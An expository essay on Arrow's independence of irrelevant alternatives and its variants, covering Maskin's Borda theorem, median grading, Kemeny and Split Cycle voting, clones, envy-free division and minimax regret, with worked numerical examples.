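Maskin makes this precise by imagining an observer who sees a voter's ranking but not the utilities behind it. Before seeing the ranking, the observer has no reason to expect more utility from one option than from another, so any three utility levels are equally likely to belong to x, y and z in any order. Suppose the levels are 10, 6 and 1. If the voter ranks the options x, z, y, the gap between x and y is 10 − 1 = 9. If the ranking is x, y, z, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4, and if it is z, x, y, the gap is 6 − 1 = 5. The same holds for any three levels,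 so on average the gap is larger when z lies between x and y.

The two smaller gaps always add up to the larger one, so their average is half of it. The Borda count uses the same proportion, giving a difference of two points when z is in between and one point when it is not.

The inference depends on the symmetry assumption. Maskin defends this assumption for a group that chooses its rule long before it knows what the options will be. The assumption is harder to defend once the group knows the options, since z may turn out to be a near copy of y.

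### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin's replacement for Arrow's condition also takes into account how many options each person ranks between x and y. The group ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles only if each person ranks them the same way in both, with the same number of options between them. In the example, the 45 percent have one option between x and y in the first profile and none in the second, so the result may change. The modified condition still excludes plurality and instant-runoff voting, because votes can split under both even when nobody ranks the third candidate between the other two.

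Maskin proved in 2025 that only the Borda count meets this condition together with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options and three further requirements:

- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y in some people's rankings, it does not fall relative to y in the group's, and a tie between them becomes a win for x.
- Ranking consistency: if every district of an electorate, voting separately, produces the same ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking also comes first when all the districts vote together.
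- Continuity: as opinion shifts gradually, the group ranking cannot go from x above y to y above x without passing through a tie.

The theorem assumes that voters form a continuum, so any fraction of them is possible, and that no individual's ranking contains ties. Maskin argues that nearly every standard voting rule meets the other requirements, so the modified condition is what singles out the Borda count.

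Condorcet's three rankings show the central idea of the proof. Suppose a third of the voters rank the options x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. If the rule ranked x above y, equal treatment would force it to rank y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. The options must therefore tie. In this profile, two thirds of the voters rank x one place above y, and the remaining third rank y two places above x. By the modified condition, x and y tie in any other profile of these three rankings that has the same proportions. By positive responsiveness, x beats y if more than two thirds of voters rank x above y, and y beats x if fewer do. The Borda count gives the same results, because a voter who puts y two places above x exactly cancels two who put x one place above y.

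This cancelling is the kind of comparison between people that Arrow wanted to exclude. Maskin points out that such comparisons aren't stated in any of his requirements and emerge only when all the requirements apply together. People who agree with Arrow that strength of feeling can't be measured on a common scale across people will see this as a reason to reject the modified condition. But if a group has to strike some balance, as others think, they may find it a fair default to count one place in one person's ranking the same as one place in another's.

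### Are there alternatives to the Borda count?

The theorem needs ranking consistency when there are three candidates. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed rules for three candidates, other than the Borda count, that satisfy the modified condition, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, positive responsiveness and equal treatment of voters and candidates.

His construction divides the six possible rankings into two camps. One contains Condorcet's rankings (x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y), and the other contains their reversals. The rule calculates each camp's Borda points separately, then multiplies them by 2 plus the camp's share of the electorate, so a ballot counts for slightly more in the larger camp. This is compatible with the modified condition because the positions of x and y on a ballot determine its camp. Anyone who ranks x one place above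 y, or y two places above x, must have one of Condorcet's rankings.

Gendler gives a case with 31 voters in which his rule disagrees with the Borda count:

| Voters | Position of x | Camp | Borda lead of x over y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | One place above y | Condorcet's rankings | 19 |
| 8 | Two places below y | Condorcet's rankings | −16 |
| 4 | One place below y | Reversals | −4 |

Under the Borda count, y wins by one point. Under Gendler's rule, x's lead of 3 in the larger camp is multiplied by 2 + 27/31, or about 2.87, and its deficit of 4 in the smaller camp by 2 + 4/31, or about 2.13, so x wins narrowly, 8.61 to 8.52. Nobody has offered a reason to weight ballots this way, and Gendler calls the combination pathological. But it shows that, with three candidates, a group can respect the gaps on ballots without using the Borda count.

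In a second paper, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2025) proved that with four or more candidates and any finite number of voters, the only rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, the modified condition and equal treatment of voters and candidates are the Borda count, its exact reverse and a rule that ties everyone. Weak Pareto excludes the last two. The proof needs neither ranking consistency nor continuity. The trick with the two camps, for example, fails when there is a fourth candidate. A voter who ranks x two places above y may have either z or the fourth candidate in between, so the gap no longer determines how that voter ranks x, y and z.

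Maskin left the case of finite electorates open. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) resolved it by replacing continuity with a requirement that the result not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

These theorems support the Borda count over any other rule that uses only the gaps between options on a ballot. Voters can still manipulate it by widening those gaps, as the members of the Institut de France did when they put their favorites' rivals last.

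### Grades instead of rankings

A group can also ask voters for more than a ranking. For example, each voter might give every option one of five grades: excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Two voters who both prefer A to B may then submit different ballots, since one may think B is acceptable and the other that it is terrible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's condition for such ballots. If each person gives x the same grade in two profiles, and also gives y the same grade in both, the group ranking of x and y is the same in both. Median grading satisfies this. It lists all the grades for an option from top to bottom, takes the one in the middle, and ranks the options by these middle grades. Here are Condorcet's three voters with grades added:

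| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Good | Acceptable |
| 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 3 | Poor | Terrible | Good |
| Median | Poor | Good | Acceptable |

The group ranking is B, C, A, with no cycle. Regrading C cannot affect the order of A and B, because each option's median depends only on its own grades. With an odd number of at least three voters, median grading also satisfies the other conditions of Arrow's theorem once we restate them for grades. For instance, nobody is a dictator, because if one voter grades A above B and everyone else gives them the same two grades in reverse, B has the higher median.

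Adding up numerical scores works for the same reason. If voters score each option from 0 to 10, the total for x depends only on the scores for x, and the totals always produce a ranking.

Neither method contradicts Arrow's theorem, because the restated condition is weaker than his. It applies only when every voter's grades for x and y stay the same, while Arrow's applies whenever every voter still ranks x and y in the same order, even if the grades change. If voter 1 becomes stricter and grades A good, B poor and C terrible, she still ranks the options A, B, C, but the median for B falls to poor. C then wins, and A and B tie. Arrow's condition rules out this change in the result between A and B, since all three voters rank the two as before.

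Whether the change is acceptable depends on why voter 1 graded differently. If she now thinks less of B, the group has good reason to respond. But she may have the same opinions as before and have only raised her standards, in which case her stricter grading has made the option she likes least win. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed median grading into a fuller method called majority judgment, therefore insist that voters share a "common language" of grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again.

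Wine judges trained together seem more likely to share a common language than a national electorate does. Arrow nevertheless came to take grading seriously. In a 2012 interview he described voters who call some candidates good and others bad, and said that this "changes the nature of voting".

Maskin prefers to infer intensity from rankings because he sees no good way to check a reported score. Someone's choice between x and y shows which she prefers, but not by how much. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they reveal attitudes to risk, which are not the same as strength of preference. Voters can also gain by exaggerating their scores, even when there are only two options. Someone who slightly prefers x can give it 10 and y 0, whereas under majority rule nobody gains by lying in that case.

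### Utilities without a common unit

In 1970, Amartya Sen examined group choice using a framework that replaces each person's ranking with a numerical utility for every option. He then asked which features of these numbers are meaningful. If two sets of numbers convey the same information, they must produce the same group ranking.

Suppose first that each person's utilities are measured on a scale like those for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both. Utilities of this kind show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, relative to that person's other preferences. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds with such utilities if each person has a separate scale and one person's unit can't be compared with another's.

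Independence explains why. Suppose someone gives x a utility of 7 and y a utility of 6. Changing the unit and the zero turns these into 100 and 0 without changing the preferences they represent. So with only two options, any numbers in the same order convey the same information, and the size of the gap means nothing. A third option would give the gap meaning. If z has a utility of 1, the gap between x and y is one sixth of the gap between x and z on every scale. But under independence, the group can't use z when it ranks x and y. That leaves only each person's order of x and y, which is the information Arrow's original condition allows, so his theorem applies.

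A group can let strength of preference count if it can compare different people's utilities. If everyone's utilities have a common unit, the group can add them up, as classical utilitarians propose. If utility levels are comparable, it can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is, in the spirit of John Rawls's difference principle. Both methods satisfy independence, because they rank x and y using only people's utilities from x and y. Arrow's condition therefore prevents strength of preference from counting only when there is no standard for comparing people except the options themselves.

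### When only utilities count

Pareto indifference requires the group to rank two options as tied whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Combined with independence and unrestricted domain, it makes people's utilities the only information the group may use to rank options.

To see this, suppose that x and y give people certain utilities in one profile, and that two other options, z and w, give them exactly the same utilities in another profile. Unrestricted domain allows a third profile in which x and z both have the first set of utilities while y and w both have the second. In this profile everyone is indifferent between x and z, and between y and w, so the group must tie each of these pairs. It must then rank x against y just as it ranks z against w. By independence, the same verdicts hold in the original profiles. What kind of options they are makes no difference. (If the two pairs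 share an option, the argument takes an extra step through another one.)

This is welfarism, which Arrow's condition alone does not imply. In the case of Peter and Paul, the group knew only who preferred which transfer. With comparable utilities, it also knows that a poor man starts with less utility than a rich one, and it may approve a transfer to the poor man for that reason. But it cannot give any weight to how Peter came by his money unless this affects somebody's utility. If he earned it in one case and stole it in another, and everyone's utilities are the same in both, the group must treat the two transfers alike. Anyone who thinks that rights or past conduct matter in themselves has a reason to reject independence or Pareto indifference.

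Some designers want this restriction. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses engineers who automate the rationing of shared resources, such as the capacity of a power grid that cannot take all the electricity its users generate. It states a version of the theorem in which independence, weak Pareto and continuity together imply that the system's ranking of outcomes must be a function of the costs to individuals. The theorem does not settle which function to use. An operator could minimize the total power that households have to hold back or the most that any one household has to hold back, and these aims can favour different households.

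### Scaling scores to the options at hand

Summed scores satisfy the restated condition only if a voter's score for x does not depend on what else is available. But voters may well give their favorite candidate the maximum score and their least favorite the minimum. Suppose five voters do this on a scale from 0 to 10. Three prefer x and two prefer y, so x wins by 30 points to 20. Then z enters the race. The three who favor x detest z and now give x 10, y 8 and z 0. The other two give y 10, z 9 and x 0. Now y beats x by 44 to 30, although z comes last with 18 and nobody's opinion of x or y has changed.

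The formal condition holds because the scores for y are different. But the group's choice between x and y still depends on z, now through how voters score y rather than through the counting rule.

Relative utilitarianism builds the same scaling into the rule. It sets each person's utility at 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best, then adds up everyone's utilities for each option. The utilities come from preferences between lotteries. Someone who is indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery with a 90 percent chance of the best option and a 10 percent chance of the worst gives y a utility of 0.9. Scaling makes the distance from worst to best count the same for everyone, without using any evidence about whose feelings are stronger overall.

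Hall and colleagues treat this kind of scaling as a defect. In their example, two people bear costs of 2 and 4 under x, 4 and 2 under y, and 3 each under a third option. If we divide each person's costs by the range of that person's costs, x and y tie. If the third option's costs change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 2, and x beats y. Hall and colleagues object that someone could manipulate the ranking of x and y by changing how people evaluate the third option.

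Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, see preferences over other options as useful information for ranking two options. They borrow an example from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, but preferences between x and y alone don't indicate what is at stake. Preferences over other conceivable options, in which one of the four dies instead, suggest that losing a toy is trivial compared with dying.

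Peitler and Schlag start from Condition 3, Arrow's version of independence for whole menus. They distinguish it from menu independence, which requires that removing options from the menu not change how the group ranks the rest. Arrow's single group ranking guarantees menu independence. They also require a stronger form of Pareto, equal treatment of individuals, and that the group's preferences between lotteries be as consistent as an individual's. No rule meets all these requirements, but a small change to either independence or menu independence makes one possible.

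The change concerns options "comparable" to a given set, meaning that each person is indifferent between the option and some lottery over that set. The lottery may differ from person to person, so the option only has to be no better than each person's best option in the set and no worse than their worst. If there are enough possible options, each change leaves exactly one rule.

| Weakened requirement | New version | Resulting rule |
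|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | Only removing comparable options must leave the ranking of the rest unchanged | Add utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the menu |
| Independence | Only preferences about comparable options outside the menu must make no difference | Add utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over all possible options |

The proof builds on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a group's preferences between lotteries are consistent and satisfy Pareto indifference, they can be represented by a weighted sum of individual utilities. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag imagine an extra option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. Equal treatment makes the group indifferent between these options, so each person's distance from worst to best must have the same weight. The extra options lie within everyone's existing range, so they are comparable, and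 removing them changes nothing.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had reached the version scaled over all possible options in a different way in 1999. Their counterpart to Arrow's condition, independence of redundant alternatives, excludes much less information. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options. Suppose one person values x at 1 and y at 0, and another values x at 0 and y at 1. A compromise that each values at 0.5 is redundant, because tossing a coin between x and y is just as good for both. A compromise that each values at 0.8 is comparable but not redundant, because no lottery over x and y gives both people that much. Peitler and Schlag's conditions are closer to Arrow's because they require a group to ignore more than Dhillon and Mertens's do.

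The two rules in the table can disagree sharply, as they do in the kindergarten example. If only x and y are on the menu, scaling over the menu gives each child a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for the other. Then x wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. Scaling over all possible options, including those in which another child dies, gives x a total of 4 and y a total close to 5, so y wins.

Scaling over all possible options also changes some ordinary economic judgments. Peitler and Schlag describe a company that can charge students $20 and adults $35 for the same product, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the usual measure of what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, is higher with a single price ($82,500) than with separate prices ($71,250). But a single price cuts the students' surplus from 25 percent of its possible maximum to about 6 percent, and raises the adults' from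 25 percent to about 33 percent. If the groups are equally large, the sum of scaled utilities is higher with separate prices.

These percentages depend on which prices count as possible. Peitler and Schlag allow any price from the cost of production upwards. If adults could never pay more than $40, their worst case would be better, their scale would be shorter, and each dollar of their surplus would count for more. Discussing a related proposal by Yves Sprumont, Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can choose the outcomes used for comparison could justify nearly any decision. Their own rule has a milder version of this problem whenever people disagree about what is possible.

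## Majority rule, fair division and weaker forms of the condition

Arrow's condition also conflicts with the aims of following the majority and dividing goods fairly. Pairwise majority voting satisfies the condition, but Condorcet's cycle shows that such voting doesn't always produce a ranking. So a group that wants to follow majorities as far as possible must sometimes let a third option affect how it ranks a pair.

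*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) points out that a change by one voter can create this problem. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so A clearly defeats B. The second voter then switches to B, C, A, which completes Condorcet's cycle. A still leads B by two votes to one. But a rule that treats voters and candidates equally can no longer let A defeat B, because B would then have to defeat C, and C would have to defeat A, leaving no winner.

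Holliday and Pacuit conclude that Arrow's condition rests on a fallacy. The size of A's lead over B depends only on how voters rank those two, but whether it is large enough for A to defeat B can depend on the rest of the election. Similarly, whether someone counts as tall depends on who else is in the group. They give the same answer to Patty and Penn, who restated the condition in terms of a single voter. In this case, one voter changes only how she ranks A and C, yet the verdict on A and B has to change.

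### Local independence and the Kemeny ranking

In 1988, H. Peyton Young used a weaker requirement called local independence, which applies only to options that are neighbours in the group ranking. If we delete all the other options from the ballots and apply the rule again, the neighbours must stay in the same order. It follows that, even when the menu is fixed, the group must rank x and y in the same order in two profiles if each voter ranks them in the same order in both profiles and they are neighbours in both group rankings. Arrow's condition requires this even when they are not neighbours.

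A rule that the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959 satisfies local independence. It compares every possible group ranking with the ballots and counts one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair the other way. The ranking with the fewest disagreements wins. Consider nine voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |

A beats B by seven votes to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. The margins in this cycle are 5, 3 and 1.

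| Possible group ranking | Disagreements on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which overrules only the smallest majority. If C withdraws, A still ranks above B, and if A withdraws, B still ranks above C. But if B withdraws, C ranks above A, having beaten it by five votes to four. Local independence permits this reversal because B was ranked between them.

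Kemeny's rule always keeps a block of neighbouring options in the same order when the other options are removed, because the order within the block affects only the disagreements within it. If another order produced fewer disagreements there, it would also reduce the total, and the original ranking would not have won. The Borda count can reverse neighbours. In the village, it ranked the library directly above the garden, but the garden wins when only those two remain.

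Young proved that only Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence, weak Pareto, equal treatment of voters and options, and the requirement that if two groups of voters produce the same ranking separately, they also produce it when they vote together. He also credited Condorcet with a statistical argument for the rule. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. The votes cast are then most probable if the Kemeny ranking is the correct one. The argument applies better to a panel estimating a fact than to an electorate whose members want different things.

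### Setting aside the weakest win

Kemeny's rule keeps Arrow's requirement of a full ranking. Holliday and Pacuit drop that requirement and determine only which candidates defeat which others. An undefeated candidate wins. They replace Arrow's independence condition with one they call Coherent IIA.

Suppose x defeats y in one election, and every voter ranks x and y the same way in a second. Coherent IIA requires x to defeat y in the second election too if the majority margins differ only because other candidates have dropped out, or because margins on other pairs have shrunk or disappeared. Such changes can remove or weaken a cycle but cannot create or strengthen one. The condition therefore allows x to stop defeating y when a new cycle appears.

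A defeat can never reverse if every voter's ranking of the two candidates stays the same. Suppose that x defeated y in one election and y defeated x in another, although every voter ranked the two the same way in both. Both defeats would still hold if all the other candidates withdrew, so x and y would have to defeat each other on identical two-candidate ballots, which is impossible.

Holliday and Pacuit's own method, Split Cycle, satisfies this condition. It finds the smallest win in every majority cycle, then discards all of those wins together. The remaining majority wins count as defeats. With the nine voters above, it discards C's win over A, the smallest of the three. A then defeats B, B defeats C, and A wins because no candidate defeats it. Unlike Kemeny's rule, Split Cycle does not rank A against C.

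A cycle affects only wins between its members. If a fourth candidate, D, lost to each of the others by one vote, all three losses would count as defeats, even though C's equally narrow win over A does not. A Condorcet winner belongs to no cycle and so defeats everyone. At least one candidate is always undefeated. If everyone were defeated, some of the defeats would form a cycle, but the method discards the smallest win in every cycle.

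Coherent IIA explains why C's win over A must be discarded. Suppose a rule let C defeat A. We could change the ballots so that A beats B and B beats C by only one vote each, without changing how anyone ranks A and C. By Coherent IIA, C would still defeat A. But the three margins would now be equal, so a rule that treats voters and candidates equally would also have A defeat B and B defeat C, leaving no winner.

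Holliday and Pacuit extend this argument to all elections using three mild requirements. Doubling every ballot must preserve defeats, adding two voters with opposite rankings must change nothing, and in a two-candidate race, a winning candidate who gains support must still win. Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that meets all their requirements, because any defeat under another such rule is also a defeat under Split Cycle. The other rules include one under which no candidate ever defeats another.

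### What Split Cycle gives up

Split Cycle avoids Arrow's theorem by relaxing both independence and the requirement of a ranking. Relaxing only one of them is not enough.

Suppose the group still wants a full ranking but only forbids reversals. If everyone ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the group cannot rank x above y in one and below it in the other. Baigent proved in 1987 that with at least four options and weak Pareto, some voter then has a veto: whenever that voter prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y above x. A rule that treated voters equally would have to give every voter this veto, which is impossible. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, one voter ranks the options x, y, z, and another ranks them z, x, y. The first voter's veto keeps z from ranking above y, and the second's keeps x from ranking above z. The group therefore cannot rank x above y, which violates weak Pareto.

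The group could instead keep Arrow's condition and require only that defeats never form a cycle. Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that vetoes appear again if the rule also treats options equally and never penalizes an option for gaining support. If the voters are divided into as many groups as there are options, at least one group can block any defeat its members all oppose. With five candidates and equal treatment of voters, any fifth of the electorate would have this power.

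A drawback of giving up the ranking is that more than one candidate can remain undefeated, even when no two margins are equal. Suppose A beats D by 1, B beats A by 3, D beats B by 5, A beats C by 7, C beats B by 9, and D beats C by 11. A, D and B form a cycle whose smallest win is A's over D, and A, C and B form another whose smallest win is B's over A. Discarding those two wins leaves both A and D undefeated, so the group needs a tie-break.

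The result can also depend on how officials handle the death of a candidate, as in Arrow's example. If B dies after the nine voters have filed their ballots, keeping the original defeats leaves A and C level, but deleting B's name and recounting makes C the winner. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, for any rule without cycles of defeats, the two procedures always agree only if the rule satisfies a version of Arrow's condition that also covers changes in the list of candidates.

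Some voting methods offer a narrower guarantee against spoilers. If A would win without B, and no majority prefers B to A, then A remains undefeated when B runs. In Burlington, this would have protected Andy Montroll from Kurt Wright. In the 2021 Minneapolis cycle, Split Cycle would discard the smallest win, Robin Wonsley Worlobah's over Yusra Arab, leaving Arab undefeated among the three. Worlobah would beat Arab if Cam Gordon withdrew, but the guarantee does not cover Worlobah because a majority preferred Gordon to her.

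### Clones

Maskin's modified condition permits the Borda count, which Coherent IIA excludes. Holliday and Pacuit object that the Borda count still allows spoilers. In their example, three voters prefer A to C and two prefer C to A, so A wins. Then B enters, and every voter ranks B directly below C. With two points for a first place and one for a second, C now beats A seven points to six.

B is a clone of C in the sense that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Independence of clones requires that adding or removing a clone not affect whether the winner comes from the set, or whether any particular candidate outside it wins. A party can gain by running clones under the Borda count, while clones can hurt each other under plurality by splitting their supporters' votes.

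Kemeny's rule also violates the condition. In the nine-voter example, the winner changes from A to B if C is replaced with six clones, each of whom loses to B by three votes and beats A by one. Ranking A first, then B and then the clones overrules six one-vote majorities, for a total of 6. Ranking B first, then the clones and then A overrules only A's five-vote majority over B, for a total of 5. Split Cycle still elects A, because each clone's win over A is the smallest in a cycle with A and B.

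Independence of clones covers few real elections, because two candidates are not clones if even one voter ranks someone else between them. A rule can therefore satisfy the condition and still let similar candidates affect the result. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it but still produced a spoiler in Alaska, where the two Republicans were not clones because 19,119 voters ranked Mary Peltola between them. In Maskin's example of vote splitting, John Kasich and Marco Rubio are not clones either, because 35 percent of voters rank Donald Trump between them.

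### Ann, Bob and the fruit

Fair division conflicts with Arrow's condition even with only two people and no cycle. A division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. A proposed transfer would move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Both always want more fruit, so Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it, whatever their other preferences.

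Whether the transfer creates or removes envy depends on their tastes. Suppose first that both consider an apple worth 9/7 of an orange, and then that both consider it worth 7/9. The table gives the share of the total stock of 13 apples and 13 oranges that each person would find exactly as good as their own basket.

| Value of an apple | Division | Ann's basket | Bob's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/7 of an orange | Before the transfer | 50% | 50% |
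| 9/7 of an orange | After the transfer | 58% | 42% |
| 7/9 of an orange | Before the transfer | 42% | 58% |
| 7/9 of an orange | After the transfer | 50% | 50% |

With the first set of tastes, the original division is envy-free, and the transfer would make Bob envy Ann. With the second, Ann envies Bob until the transfer makes the baskets equally attractive. A group that rewards envy-free divisions should therefore reject the transfer in the first case and approve it in the second. Arrow's condition forbids this, because Ann and Bob rank the two divisions the same way in both cases. To tell whether Ann envies Bob, the group has to know how she would rank a third division, in which they swap baskets.

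Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, report that some version of Arrow's impossibility usually still holds when the rule for forming group rankings only has to handle ordinary economic preferences, such as those of people dividing goods, who usually want more for themselves. The main exception is single-peaked preferences over options on a line.

Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social choice and just institutions*, argues instead that Arrow's demands were unreasonable. He proposes weak independence, which he attributes to Bengt Hansson and Elisha Pazner. It lets the group's ranking of x and y depend on how each person ranks them and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as x or as y. In the example, Ann finds different baskets as good as her own in the two cases, so the group's verdict may differ too.

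### How much more the group needs to know

Weak independence permits a rule based on work by Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978. The rule uses a reference bundle of goods, such as the whole stock of fruit. For each person, it finds the fraction of the bundle that the person considers exactly as good as their own basket, and it ranks divisions by the smallest of these fractions. In the table, with the first set of tastes, the smallest fraction is 50 percent for the original division and 42 percent for the division after the transfer, so the original ranks higher. With the second set, the figures are reversed and the division after the transfer ranks higher.

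The rule always produces a ranking, treats people equally and satisfies weak Pareto. It doesn't compare how happy Ann and Bob are, because each fraction comes from one person's own preferences about fruit.

Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, studied how much information such a rule needs. An indifference curve contains all the baskets of goods that a person finds equally good. For preferences over several goods, they asked which parts of these curves would let the rule satisfy weak Pareto without a dictator, and which would also let it treat people equally.

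| Information allowed besides preferences on the pair | Can it avoid a dictator? | Can it treat people equally? |
|---|---|---|
| The rate at which each person would trade one good for another at each basket | No | No |
| Each curve within a fixed distance of the basket | Yes | No |
| Each curve within the smallest total stock that makes both divisions possible | No | No |
| The point where each curve crosses a line through a reference bundle | Yes | Yes |
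| The whole of each curve | Yes | Yes |

Trading rates don't help because, even with those rates fixed, there are sets of divisions that people could rank in any order, and Arrow's theorem applies to these sets. The second row avoids a dictator only in a technical sense. In the rule that Fleurbaey and colleagues use to prove it, one person decides unless both of her baskets are close to worthless, in which case a second person decides. One point on each curve is enough for equal treatment, but that point may be far from the baskets being compared.

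Someone must choose the reference bundle, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose Ann considers an apple worth 9/7 of an orange, while Bob considers it worth 7/9. If the reference bundle is nine apples and one orange, the smallest share is 1.18 bundles before the transfer and 1.36 after it, so the rule ranks the division after the transfer higher. If the bundle is one apple and nine oranges, the figures are reversed and the rule ranks that division lower. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that the bundle need not be arbitrary, since it could be the total available resources or reflect a view about fairness. If it is Ann and Bob's total of 13 apples and 13 oranges, the two divisions tie.

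Arrow's argument about observable preferences also counts against weak independence, because a choice between the two divisions doesn't reveal what Ann thinks of Bob's basket. But her purchases of fruit at different prices could reveal much about that. Arrow approved of using indifference curves in welfare economics, and described his condition as taking the demand for observability "one step farther".

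If every voter submits a strict ranking, weak independence is equivalent to Arrow's condition. The extra information it allows is about which other candidates a voter finds exactly as good as x or y, and in a strict ranking there are none. The condition still rules out the Borda count, which uses the number of candidates between x and y, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

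## One person choosing from a set of options

Economists and decision theorists also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on the choices of a single person, who has nobody else's preferences to combine with her own. They usually mean contraction consistency, not Arrow's condition. Contraction consistency requires that if she chooses an option from a set, she still chooses it when other options are removed.

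### From choices to a ranking

Contraction consistency alone does not guarantee that a person is choosing from the top of a ranking. Sen called it property alpha and paired it with an expansion condition, property beta. Under beta, if a person chooses both x and y from a menu, meaning that she finds either acceptable, she must choose both or neither from any larger menu that contains the first. In Sen's example, alpha implies that a world champion from Pakistan must also be a champion of Pakistan. Beta implies that if Pakistan has two joint champions and one of them is a world champion, the other is too.

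Someone who always picks the top of a ranking satisfies both conditions. Conversely, if she satisfies both and chooses something from every finite menu, then she always picks the top of some ranking. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin 1979) credits this result to Herzberger. The ranking places x at least as high as y whenever she chooses x from a menu of just those two.

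This ranking must be transitive. Suppose she chooses x when offered x and y, and y when offered y and z, possibly along with the other option each time. She must choose at least one option when offered all three. If she chooses y, then by alpha she also chooses y when offered only x and y. She chooses x from that pair too, so by beta she also chooses x from all three. If she chooses z from all three, the same reasoning shows that she also chooses y, and therefore x. She therefore chooses x from all three in every case, and by alpha she chooses it when offered x and z. Similar steps show that her choices from any finite menu are exactly the top-ranked options.

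In 1973 Charles Plott proposed a weaker requirement, path independence. A person facing a long menu might divide it into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the options she picked. Path independence requires the same final choice however she divides the menu. Arrow had given path independence as a reason for wanting a group ranking, but Plott pointed out that choices can be path independent without a ranking. Alpha and beta together imply path independence, which implies alpha but not beta.

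### Minimax regret

The best-known rule that violates contraction consistency is minimax regret, which is for people who know each option's payoff in each possible state of the world but cannot say how probable the states are. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, traces the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. An option's regret in a state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

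Suppose a farmer can plant crop A, which earns 6 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, or crop B, which earns 0 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one.

| Crop | Wet payoff | Dry payoff | Wet regret | Dry regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

After the rule picks crop A, a seed merchant offers crop C, which loses 4 in a wet year and earns 9 in a dry one.

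| Crop | Wet payoff | Dry payoff | Wet regret | Dry regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | −4 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Now the rule picks B. C raises the best dry-year payoff from 5 to 9, which adds 4 to the dry-year regret of both A and B. A's largest regret is now 9, while B's is still 6, from a wet year. The farmer chooses B from the three crops but not from A and B alone, so contraction consistency fails.

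Path independence fails too. If the farmer first narrows A and B down to A and then compares A with C, the largest regrets are 9 for A and 10 for C, so she plants A. She therefore chooses A over each of the other crops in a pairwise comparison, but not when all three are available.

Only some additions can have this effect. Regrets stay the same unless the new option pays more than every existing one in at least one state. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that adding an option that another option beats in every state therefore makes no difference. Someone deciding between one $10 lottery ticket and two $5 tickets, for instance, can ignore the possibility of burning the $10. (People do not always ignore such options, as experiments with decoys show.)

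### Rules for choosing without probabilities

In the early 1950s several mathematicians and economists drew up lists of conditions for judging such rules. The statistician Herman Chernoff published his list in 1954, but it had circulated earlier. Leonid Hurwicz took the conditions for his own rule from a Cowles Commission discussion paper by Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared various rules in the same way and appeared in a 1954 volume on decision processes. In the same volume, Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak tested proposed rules against contraction consistency, which they called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

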